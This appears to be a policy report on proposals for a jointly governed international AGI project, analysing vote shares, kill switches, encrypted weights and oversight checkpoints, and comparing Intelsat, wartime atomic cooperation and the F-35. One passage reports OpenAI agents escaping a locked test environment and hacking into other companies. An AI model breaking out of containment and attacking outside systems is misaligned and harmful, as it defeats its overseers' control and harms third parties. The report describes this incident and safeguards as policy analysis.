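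The design is ambiguous about how much this restrains Washington. Votes are proportional to equity, but companies that buy equity get no votes. Forethought also says that the United States gets 52% of votes. These rules are consistent only if every share carries a vote. The table shows the results for that case and two others, assuming that the 10% for countries in good standing always carries votes.

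| Assumption | US | Other founders | Countries in good standing | Buyers of the 23% | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equity votes | 52% | 15% | 10% | 23% | 14.7 points |
| Companies hold the 23% without votes | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13% | 0% | None |
| Companies hold the 23%, but the US is fixed at 52% of votes | 52% | 28.8% | 19.2% | 0% | 14.7 points |

If all equity votes, the United States and the other founders together have 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If the eight have equal stakes and one dissents, the rest need support from the outside buyers or the countries in good standing.

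If companies hold the whole 23%, only 77 of the 100 points carry votes. The United States then has 52 of those 77, or 67.5%, and meets the two-thirds threshold alone. It would reach the threshold as soon as companies held 22 points, and could meet it from the start if unsold shares carried no votes. The founder count would then be the only check on the United States, which would still need five of its eight partners.

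The draft treaty, however, omits the founder count and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This may be a mistake, since the main text includes the count twice, but as the treaty is written, Washington could release the weights or amend the treaty even if every other member objected.

In all three cases the United States could also block any decision it disliked. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, so the United States could block any attempt to punish its own violations. Starting a training run is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently order one alone, as long as it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

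Some small founders might not qualify for a seat on the board, which requires more than 1% of the investment. If the eight divided their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2%. It would still count as much as the United States towards the six founders.

### An allied partnership modelled on the F-35

Belfield names Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as possible members. Nvidia, ASML, TSMC and the leading American developers could be partners. He thinks the US government would prefer their voluntary help to nationalisation, which would cost trillions at market prices and face strong legal opposition if the government tried to pay less.

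The partnership would begin with a pilot. Companies would already have ordered the current generation of AI chips, so the governments would promise to buy the next one. They would use those chips to build a cluster and train one frontier model, testing it before, during and after training. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for something larger.

Belfield would have chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership for a set period. The plan would not ban private frontier training, but developers would have to join the partnership, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. After a training run, the partnership could pass its used chips to licensed firms in member countries.

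Users in member countries might use the finished model over the internet, which would keep the weights in one place. Alternatively, a licensed body in each country could hold a copy and run it locally, with monitoring similar to that used for nuclear fuel. After the events of June 2026, allies would want their own copies because Washington could not switch them off so easily.

Belfield considers giving members a veto, one vote each, or votes that reflect their contributions. Any of these could lead to deadlock or to the United States losing a vote, so he expects Washington to make the decisions itself and notify or consult the others. Allies could negotiate terms before they joined, object later, and leave if they were ignored. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. Staff might have to accept intrusive vetting and work in windowless rooms without their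 own phones, which Belfield admits would hurt recruitment and slow research.

He argues for including allies on grounds of money, resources and reassurance. In 2024 he estimated that the computing centre for a frontier training run in 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, so much that a company could be risking its future on it. Companies have so far kept up with rising costs, which weakens the argument about money. His argument about reassurance has held up better. A rival that fears a surprise attack with advanced AI would worry less if Washington had to bring several allies and companies into the plan.

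The main objection is that the United States might not want to share such powerful technology, partly for fear of spies. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that it would keep the clusters, get first access and have the final say. These terms might satisfy Washington, but they remove much of what the allies would be paying for. A parliament asked to contribute $19 billion would probably want at least guaranteed access.

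### Open global investment

Bostrom bases his model on companies because they already exist and because investors and courts understand property rights. The model allows for one developer or several, and he does not choose between them. In the single-company version, an American firm he calls AGI Corp sells shares around the world. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could also buy shares, with each country perhaps limited to 20%.

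AGI Corp could separate profits from control by issuing different classes of share. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B ten and a class C a thousand. Anyone might buy class A shares, while the other classes could be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread, but the structure does not ensure this. If the founders held 1% of the shares as class C and the public held the rest as class A, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

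The US government would keep its ordinary powers, such as blocking an unsafe product, halting development until the company met a safety standard, or vetting the technical staff. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. It would not need a treaty or a large budget, and it would collect most of the tax on the company's profits. This is therefore the easiest of the three designs for the United States to accept, as listed AI companies with foreign shareholders already show.

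Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than an American state project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned the whole project equally, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The difference is small and concerns wealth more than control, which a few class C shareholders could monopolise.

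Critics doubt that a profit-seeking company should make decisions that could endanger everyone. Bostrom replies that the company and the host government would each have something like a veto, whereas a state project needs only the government's approval. That is an advantage if the government uses its veto well, but pre-release testing is still voluntary in the United States. Allies face a further problem, because owning part of Anthropic would not have kept its models running abroad in June 2026.

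Bostrom says he holds the proposal tentatively and wants people to compare it with the alternatives. It may be most useful for attracting money. A Gulf fund could receive part of the profits without its government voting on what the AI may do, if the fund bought only shares with few votes.

### What would stop the United States from defecting?

The other members would mainly fear that the United States might seize the data centres once the project had built AGI. Because the United States could block any vote to enforce the rules, Forethought also proposes technical safeguards. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

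If any one government could switch off the data centres, a single hacked ministry or angry prime minister could stop the whole project. Bostrom describes a better design, in which each country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. If the nine founders required six messages, at least four of them would have to withhold their messages to stop the data centres.

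The United States might refuse even this. MacAskill suggests a milder arrangement in the footnotes to *An international project to develop AGI*, the Forethought newsletter version of his proposal. Each founder would own a share of the chips and could destroy only its own. With half the compute on American soil, the United States could lose at most the other half. That loss would deter it only if it still needed the other half to stay ahead.

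As a second safeguard, the project would encrypt the weights so that nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, which relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and six points fix a polynomial of degree five. The project would choose a random curve of degree five that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the decryption key, and give each founder one other point on the curve. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five would learn nothing about the key.

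This works well for weights in storage. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and its weights change constantly during training, so whoever controls the machines then might copy them. Secure enclaves, protected areas inside a chip, could make copying much harder, but the founders would have to trust or inspect the chips' design, which is mostly American. A kill switch could not retrieve a copy that had already been taken elsewhere.

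Belfield describes a related control in his plan for international chip rules. The chips for a frontier training run would start only after every party had approved the run cryptographically, giving each a veto. He expects such features to take time to develop, so an urgent project might have to begin without them.

Putting half the data centres outside the United States is probably the most reliable protection, since an American president would need more than a court order to take them. But training across separate sites is slower. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. He prefers a single American location partly for that reason, though it would lack this protection.

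None of these measures would help if the members agreed to build something dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) addresses that risk by proposing internal checks for an AGI project run by the US government. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. These teams or the leadership could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse a new training run, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

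A shared programme could adopt all of this, but the founders, not only Congress, would need to give the board its authority. The programme should also send the warnings to every founder at the same time. Otherwise the United States could learn of a dangerous capability weeks before the partners whose consent it needed.

### Would a shared programme be desirable?

Belfield ranks his partnership against private companies and a national project on seven qualities. He puts it first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says they are meant to contribute to the debate, not settle it.

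The strongest argument for sharing is that it limits the power of any one government. A president who wanted to use AGI to rule without opposition would find it harder if Japan and Germany held part of the key. But a shared programme concentrates power more than several private developers do. Belfield accepts that it might turn four frontier projects into one, and MacAskill's design would give the US government a majority in that project. Today Washington can restrict companies but does not own their models. Supporters are right that rising costs are already leaving only a few companies at the frontier, but a few competitors are still safer than one if the main danger is a seizure of power.

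Bureaucracy is the other common worry. Bostrom points out that a treaty would take longer to arrange than an investment, and that international organisations are often slow. MacAskill hopes a small founding group would agree faster, and he would let most decisions pass on American votes alone. But that speeds up decisions by reducing the allies' influence. The major decisions, which would still need allied votes, might also be the urgent ones, such as whether to deploy a model that could stop a cyberattack already under way.

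A bigger lead could make up for some delay, but most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States. Even if the allies owned and contributed all the compute outside the United States and China, they would increase the American total by only a quarter. Most of the gain in speed would come from merging American companies' efforts, which the US government could attempt alone. The allies would matter more for helping to keep chips away from competitors.

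Training runs three to ten times larger would bring AGI sooner, which is not always an advantage. MacAskill would gladly accept that in return for the ability to stop and start development, because he expects AI researchers of roughly human ability to do much of the safety work during a pause. People who doubt that a group of governments would pause should regard the larger runs as the most dangerous part of his plan.

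MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since he wrote it. According to the footnotes in Forethought's newsletter, he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes weaken the case for replacing private developers. A shared programme looks much better as an alternative to Washington building AGI alone than as an alternative to well-regulated companies. The present situation is closer to the second, though companies are still lightly regulated.

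### Founders and San Francisco signatories

MacAskill's nine founders and the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration, as Combs lists them, have five members in common.

| Countries | Founder of Intelsat for AGI | Signed the San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Netherlands | Yes | No |
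| India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar, UAE | No | Yes |

Germany and the Netherlands were due to sign the declaration, so the overlap could soon rise to seven. Canada and New Zealand are outside Pax Silica, but the design includes them because of their intelligence ties with Washington. Those ties matter much more for guarding model weights than for securing minerals.

India would lose the most status in moving from the San Francisco group to MacAskill's project. It signed in San Francisco as an equal but would have to buy its place in the project. If nearly every country were in good standing, India's free share would be about 0.9%, though it has more than a sixth of the world's people.

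No Gulf state is a founder, but Gulf governments could buy votes. If the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar bought the entire 23% available, they would outvote the eight other founders, who have 15%. Together with the United States they would hold 75%, enough to pass any major decision under the draft treaty as written. A Dutch or Canadian negotiator should therefore insist on restoring the founder count to the text and on a limit on how much any outside government may buy.

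## What do earlier US-led technology programmes show?

The United States has shared control of important new technologies before, but mostly when it needed something from its partners. MacAskill modelled his AI project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium, and Belfield modelled his on the F-35 fighter programme. The wartime atomic project with Britain and Canada is the closest precedent for a technology that could decide a war. All three programmes worked technically. The United States kept most of the control in each, and in two of them it later excluded a partner.

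| | Intelsat | Atomic cooperation | F-35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the US wanted | Prestige, worldwide reach, ground stations | Scientists, uranium, speed | Money, buyers, allied forces with compatible aircraft |
| Control it gave up | Major decisions needed some partners' votes | Britain could veto use of the bomb | Britain helped set requirements; the smallest partners had no direct vote |
| Time to agree | Two years for interim terms, four for permanent ones | Months in 1943, then twelve years to restore it | About six years from the programme's start to the last partner's signature |
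| Did it last? | US majority until 1973, privatised in 2001 | Broke down by 1946, restored in 1958 | Still running, with seven of its eight partners |

### Intelsat

In 1961 President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race. The Soviet Union had just put the first person in space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance*, the government also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system mainly for rich countries. The United States could have built a global system by itself, but imposing it on other countries would have ruined its propaganda value, and the system needed those countries to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

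In August 1962 Congress provided for a new company, Comsat, to build a communications satellite system with foreign partners. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. Washington insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to balance them. The interim agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964, six months after the first exploratory meeting of all these governments.

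The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gave the United States 61.0% of both the votes and the costs. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Later members could take no more than 17% between them, so their arrival could not reduce the American share below 50.6%, which was enough to win any ordinary vote.

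Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 points on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so Washington needed some European support. But if the committee had not settled certain urgent matters within 60 days, the threshold fell to 8.5. The Europeans could delay an early launch by two months, but they could not stop it if the other three sided with Washington. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

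Partners could use inventions from the project's contracts in the shared satellite system without paying royalties. The terms excluded anything to do with launchers, which could also carry nuclear warheads. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979.

Washington promised to renegotiate in return for these favourable terms. Talks began in February 1969 on a permanent agreement intended to take effect by 1 January 1970. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973, three years late. It capped the American vote at 40%, and Comsat stopped managing the system in 1979.

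The American majority lasted eight and a half years, long enough for Intelsat to achieve global coverage with the geostationary satellites that Washington preferred. Intelsat reached that coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. By 2001, when it became a private company, it faced competition from fibre-optic cables and regional satellites, and the United States no longer had a Cold War reason to support it.

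### Atomic cooperation with Britain and Canada

In 1941 Britain started the first research project to design an atomic bomb, but only the United States could afford to build the plants needed to make one during the war. Early in 1943 the Americans restricted what they told the British. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute that August with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), under which neither country would use the bomb against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent.

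A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian directed the work and divided scarce materials. Canada had not signed the agreement. On the day of the signing, a letter to the Canadian prime minister said that Roosevelt had accepted Churchill's suggestion of a Canadian member (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943).

The agreement gave Britain much less after the war. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive, because the United States was paying most of the cost. The two countries would exchange research fully, but would share the design of large plants only if that helped finish the bomb sooner.

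Two presidents then promised to continue the partnership. In September 1944 Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that full collaboration should continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. In November 1945 Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation". But when Britain asked for help building plutonium reactors, Truman replied that he had meant cooperation only in basic science.

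According to Arneson's early-1950s State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, American officials also hesitated to help build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They objected that a new agreement might have to be registered with the United Nations, where it could upset talks on international control of atomic energy, which failed anyway.

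In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which made it illegal to share most atomic information with any foreign country. The Quebec Agreement was secret, so most members of Congress who passed the act did not know what Roosevelt had promised.

Britain still had some leverage because it received half of the new uranium ore. By 1947 ore was piling up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got information in nine agreed areas. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over the use of the bomb. Arneson admitted that the Americans had shared less in those nine areas than the British wanted. The two countries thus had a working supply-chain agreement for years without a shared programme.

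Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952 and a successful hydrogen bomb design in November 1957. Congress then relaxed the law, and on 3 July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which is still in force and lets them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. Britain's bombs probably did much to restore its access, because the Americans now had fewer secrets to protect from Britain and could learn more from its work. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made Washington keener to have capable allies.

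### The F-35

The Pentagon wanted allies to help pay for the F-35, buy it, and fly aircraft that could fight alongside American ones. Eight allies joined the development phase in three tiers, according to *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Britain, alone in the top tier, was to pay 6.2% of the cost. Italy (3.1%) and the Netherlands (2.4%) were in the second tier. Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada, in the third, were to pay between 0.3% and 0.5% each. The United States was to pay the other 86.3%.

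Britain got ten posts in the programme office and helped set the aircraft's requirements and choose the main contractor. Each country in the bottom tier got one post and no direct vote on requirements. The Pentagon had wanted Britain to contribute 10%, but accepted less in exchange for concessions on matters such as sales to other countries.

The allies in the F-35 programme paid little and did not have to share any cost increases, even when the expected cost of development rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion between 1996 and 2003. But they could not control the timetable. Britain was planning an aircraft carrier around the F-35 for 2012. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024, 23 years after development began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024).

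Washington also kept control of the technology. The programme needed more than 400 export authorisations in its first phase, and officials expected over 1,000 in the next. Some information in the shared database was open only to Americans. In 2009 a Pentagon official said that no partner, including Britain, would receive the source code for the aircraft's software. The partners own their F-35s but depend on the United States for important updates.

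The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019, a year after a ceremony in Texas to hand over Turkey's first aircraft. Turkey had bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and American officials feared that Russia could use it to study how well the F-35 avoids radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026) estimates that the removal may have cost Turkish industry billions of dollars. In December 2019, Congress banned transfers of the aircraft to Turkey for as long as it had the S-400.

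President Trump said on 1 December 2026 that Turkey was getting rid of its Russian S-400s and that the United States would "give" it F-35s (Aviation Week, *Trump Green-Lights F-35s For Turkey*, 2026). But the State Department told Newdick that its position had not changed (*Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*, 2026), and neither government has named a buyer for the S-400s. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections further complicates Turkey's hopes of getting the jets (Al-Monitor, *Will Democrats block Trump’s push to deliver Turkey F-35s, lift sanctions?*, 2026).

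The State Department's draft letter on choosing sides in AI rests on similar reasoning. The case against Turkey was stronger, because a Russian radar could have gathered data on the aircraft itself, while membership of a Chinese-led organisation reveals much less about American AI.

### Private ownership

Private companies own the most important AI assets, but earlier shared programmes also relied on private companies. Lockheed Martin, a private company, builds the F-35. In an anniversary booklet, COMSAT (1978) described itself as a privately owned corporation carrying out a mandate from Congress. Telephone and telegraph companies could own half its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed only three of its fifteen directors.

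The government had far more control over these companies' markets than it has over those of AI companies. It was Lockheed's main customer for the F-35, and it owned the only rockets that could launch Comsat's satellites. It had also paid for much of the early satellite research. AI companies have developed frontier models mostly with private money and sell them to the public.

Congress's treatment of AT&T in 1962 is a partial precedent for overriding the leading company. AT&T told regulators in 1960 that it planned an international satellite system, and it launched an experimental satellite in July 1962. A month later, Congress assigned the international system to a new company, Comsat. But AT&T had only a plan and one satellite to lose, and it could buy shares in Comsat. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have large businesses, so they would want much more compensation or would fight harder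 in court.

### The American lead

The United States shared control of Intelsat despite having a large technical lead, so such a lead need not rule out a shared AI programme. But Washington shared control because it wanted something that required other countries' consent. The current administration also wants American technology to spread worldwide, but it thinks it can achieve that through exports. It would need another reason to share decisions about a frontier model, such as security or the supply of chips.

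As MacAskill and Hadshar argue, allies have more to offer in AI than they had in satellites because of their place in the chip supply chain. Britain's experience with uranium suggests that this leverage may still get them only limited access. The chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML are much harder to replace than uranium ore, so the Dutch might do better than the British did. But they should bargain before the Americans have all the chips they need. By 1946 the British had made their main contribution and had received only vague promises in return.

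Intelsat's bargain on timing could also be dangerous for allies. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position in exchange for a stronger one later. The Americans wanted the most influence over early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and were willing to give up some of it afterwards. If AI begins to speed up its own development, the early decisions may matter most and the American lead may grow. A promise of more votes after nine years would then be worth very little. Allies who think this is likely should ask for vetoes over the first training runs, even if they have to accept fewer votes later. If AI develops more slowly, Intelsat's bargain would suit them well.

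### The speed of AI

Frontier models become outdated so quickly that AI partners could not wait for a separate licence each time they exchanged information. GAO found that Lockheed could forecast its licensing work only three months ahead, and one partner complained that its companies had missed chances to bid because licences took too long. The State Department eventually approved an umbrella licence for unclassified data, covering more than 200 suppliers in partner countries. Worries about liability delayed its use for five months, but officials then cleared the first agreement under it in four working days. An AI programme would need such a licence before it started.

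Intelsat also suggests how to write an agreement that does not go out of date. The governments agreed on the votes, the costs and a date for reviewing them, but let the committee choose the satellites. An AI agreement could similarly set out who must approve a training run or a release, without specifying the model.

A thief can copy model weights but not a satellite or a fighter, so the atomic programme is a better guide than the satellite and fighter programmes to how secretive the United States would be about AI. It is likely to guard weights at least as closely as it guarded the design of plutonium plants. American doubts about reactors in Britain would also apply to storing weights in the Gulf, where Iran has already attacked data centres.

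### What allies should ask for

Allies should want Congress to approve the deal, even though this takes longer. A statute can outlast the president who made the deal, whether it helps or harms an ally. Britain had promises from two presidents but lost its access through an act of Congress. Turkey now has a promise from Trump but still faces a ban in law.

Smaller partners should also seek influence over a few important decisions. In Intelsat, Washington needed another 12.5 points of votes from other members to approve budgets and contracts, which gave the smaller ones real influence. Staff posts in the F-35 office gave partners information but little power to change the programme. A state that could pay only 1% of the cost of an AI project would do better with a share in a veto over releasing the model's weights than with seats on ten advisory committees.

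Parliaments will expect a visible return as well. Several F-35 partners told GAO that political support at home depended on their companies winning contracts worth roughly what the government had paid. But the programme mostly avoided guaranteeing contracts because guarantees can raise costs. An AI programme could instead offer data centres or guaranteed access to its models, which would be easier to promise in advance.

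### How long would it take?

Intelsat is a more realistic guide to timing than the Quebec Agreement, which took only months but was between wartime allies that already had a project to share. Kennedy publicly committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961, and the interim agreement followed 39 months later. If a president made a similar commitment to a shared AI programme in January 2027, the same pace would lead to an agreement in April 2030.

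An AI coalition could save time by preparing in advance. Comsat ordered its first satellite before the partners signed the Intelsat agreement, so the satellite was in orbit eight months after they signed. An AI programme could likewise begin with a training run that a company had already planned. A small founding group would also help, since Washington kept the Intelsat talks short by leaving out the United Nations and developing countries. If a draft text is ready and Congress is willing, setting up the coalition within two years of an American commitment seems possible. Doing so in less than a year would probably take an emergency on the scale of a war.

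These estimates are more likely too short than too long, because all three programmes reached an agreement and many proposals never do. They apply only to a shared programme. Governments could agree on joint safeguards faster, because they would not have to wait for Washington to decide whether it wanted partners in building the models.

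## What could bring the US into a shared programme by 2029?

The Trump administration will decide whether the United States negotiates a shared programme before the next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029. Judging by earlier programmes, even a well-prepared negotiation would take about two years. An agreement before the next term would therefore require a change of mind by the administration within weeks, an emergency, or a much smaller project than the ones MacAskill and Belfield designed.

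The US government is under strong pressure to act on AI, but hardly anyone is urging it to build AI with other governments. Company leaders and their staff mostly want safety rules and slower development, with private companies still owning the models.

### What the companies and their staff want

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the tools ready for later and were not asking anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company.

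The signatories could point to a recent example. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. The prisoner's dilemma is that all the companies might be safer if they slowed down together, but none wants to slow down alone, which is why they have turned to governments.

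Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the fullest case for working with other countries. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for a coalition of democracies that would put countries outside it at a growing disadvantage. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety rules, refuse to use AI for repression and coordinate economic support if AI destroyed jobs. His mutual defence proposal comes closest to a shared programme, since members would work together to ensure they had enough drones, AI-driven research and "classified AI compute". But each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei does not propose an AI model owned jointly by several governments.

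The later essays require less from foreign governments. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The other leading companies backed slower development within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would let the government block training or releases, and would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

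Other leaders spoke out the same day, 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control of AI.

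| Proposal | What it asks of foreign governments |
|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing directly; it asks Washington to support an international effort |
| Amodei's June essay | Share chips with members, deny them to adversaries, align safety rules, defend each other |
| Amodei's September essay | Help democracies' companies coordinate; China and others to accept limits that can be verified, if possible |
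| Amodei's November essay | Almost nothing, since the legislation would be American |
| Burnham's "Manchester Compact" | Agree on four principles for safe AI |

Britain wants to negotiate its compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check on developers; and AI must stay out of the hands of bad actors. The compact would become a joint safeguard if the signatories also agreed on what to do when a developer failed a check.

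Burnham first raised the idea of "a single set of global principles and standards" at the United Nations in September. Trump had told the same meeting a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

The companies' requests could still help a shared programme indirectly. If governments learned to verify how a developer used its compute, they would have one of the tools a programme needs. In its analysis of the July letter, the Institute for Progress recommends a consortium led jointly by CAISI and industry to build such tools, including a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants the international network of AI institutes to work with China's institute on common guidelines. This would be valuable work on joint safeguards, but it would not address who builds the models.

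### What the Democratic Congress may do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. They can hold hearings, demand documents, write bills and withhold funding. But they cannot negotiate with another country, and any bill they pass needs Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

Their interest in AI is mainly domestic. In July, *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported that the idea of a moratorium on data centres was "going mainstream in the party". Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also have a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts among several competing plans for a federal framework. The new majority could therefore bring the United States closer to binding safety rules. Allies would benefit, because they could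 match their own rules to an American law much more easily than to voluntary promises.

The Institute for Progress counts fourteen states considering moratoria on new data centres and notes that New York has paused permits for the largest ones. A moratorium would be a serious problem for MacAskill's design for a shared programme, which puts half of the data centres in the United States. But it would also make foreign sites more valuable. An American developer that could not build at home would have more reason to bargain with Canada or Norway, and those governments could ask for more in return than tax revenue.

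### The critics of Amodei's coalition

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, former UN official Jordan Ryan (2026) accepts Amodei's case for binding rules at home but thinks the international half of the June essay is weak. He argues that a pathogen designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government had joined the coalition. He adds that a closed group would struggle to verify what happens outside its borders, and that countries that had no part in writing its rules would have little reason to obey them. He also notes that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor cyber defences.

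Ryan prefers institutions that include rivals, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. He proposes a UN process on verifying frontier AI, with a central role for the most exposed countries in setting standards. He also proposes a body with wide membership that could restrict the most dangerous systems. He concedes that verification is hard, since talks on biological weapons inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, but he sees this as a reason to start early.

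Ryan's point about verification is strong. The Institute for Progress points out that American and Chinese developers both use a lot of compute in third countries, so a coalition of rich democracies could miss much of it. In his September essay, Amodei partly answers Ryan by adding coordination with authoritarian states. Ryan's remedy is less persuasive, at least before 2029, because the administration has rejected the idea of an international body that could restrict American models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also won broad membership on unequal terms, with five states allowed to keep their weapons. A smaller group could test verification methods first and then offer them to everyone.

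Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected in June that Amodei was proposing to block the deployment of powerful AI, when governments must restrict its development worldwide. The Decoder called the June proposal "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Amodei's November plan partly meets Amadori's objection by covering training, but only in the United States.

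Some critics distrust the companies more than the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. The fixed cost of audits is a fair concern, though a threshold that exempted small developers would address much of it.

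Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a shared programme. If a company were hired to build MacAskill's AGI while its rivals were barred from training frontier models, it would gain far more from government than it could from any audit rule.

### Three legal routes

An American president can make an international agreement in three main ways, which differ in who must approve the agreement and what it can do.

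| Route | Who approves it | What it can fund | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Nothing until both houses appropriate money | Often nothing from companies until Congress passes a law to carry it out |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Both houses and the president | Whatever Congress appropriates | Whatever the law requires, within the Constitution |
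| Executive agreement | The president alone | Only money Congress has already provided for such a purpose | Only what existing law lets the president order |

A treaty would need 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, including many from both parties. It would carry the most prestige, but a later president might be able to leave it without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did when he took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A treaty also cannot appropriate funds, so the House of Representatives would still have to agree to the spending.

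An agreement approved by Congress suits a large programme better. It needs only a majority in each house, though under the Senate's usual rules opponents can force supporters to find 60 votes. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement this way. For AI, one law could approve the agreement, provide the first funding, limit frontier training outside the project and protect the participating companies from antitrust suits. If the government took over a company, the Fifth Amendment would require fair compensation. A later president could still leave the agreement but could not repeal the law.

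An executive agreement is the quickest option. Trump could sign one with Britain or Japan next month and carry it out with powers he already has, such as export licences and government contracts. He could not use it to take over OpenAI or stop Google from training a model. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. In January 2024 the government used the Defense Production Act to collect information from frontier developers. But it never finished the rule that would have made reporting an ongoing requirement, according to the Institute for Progress.

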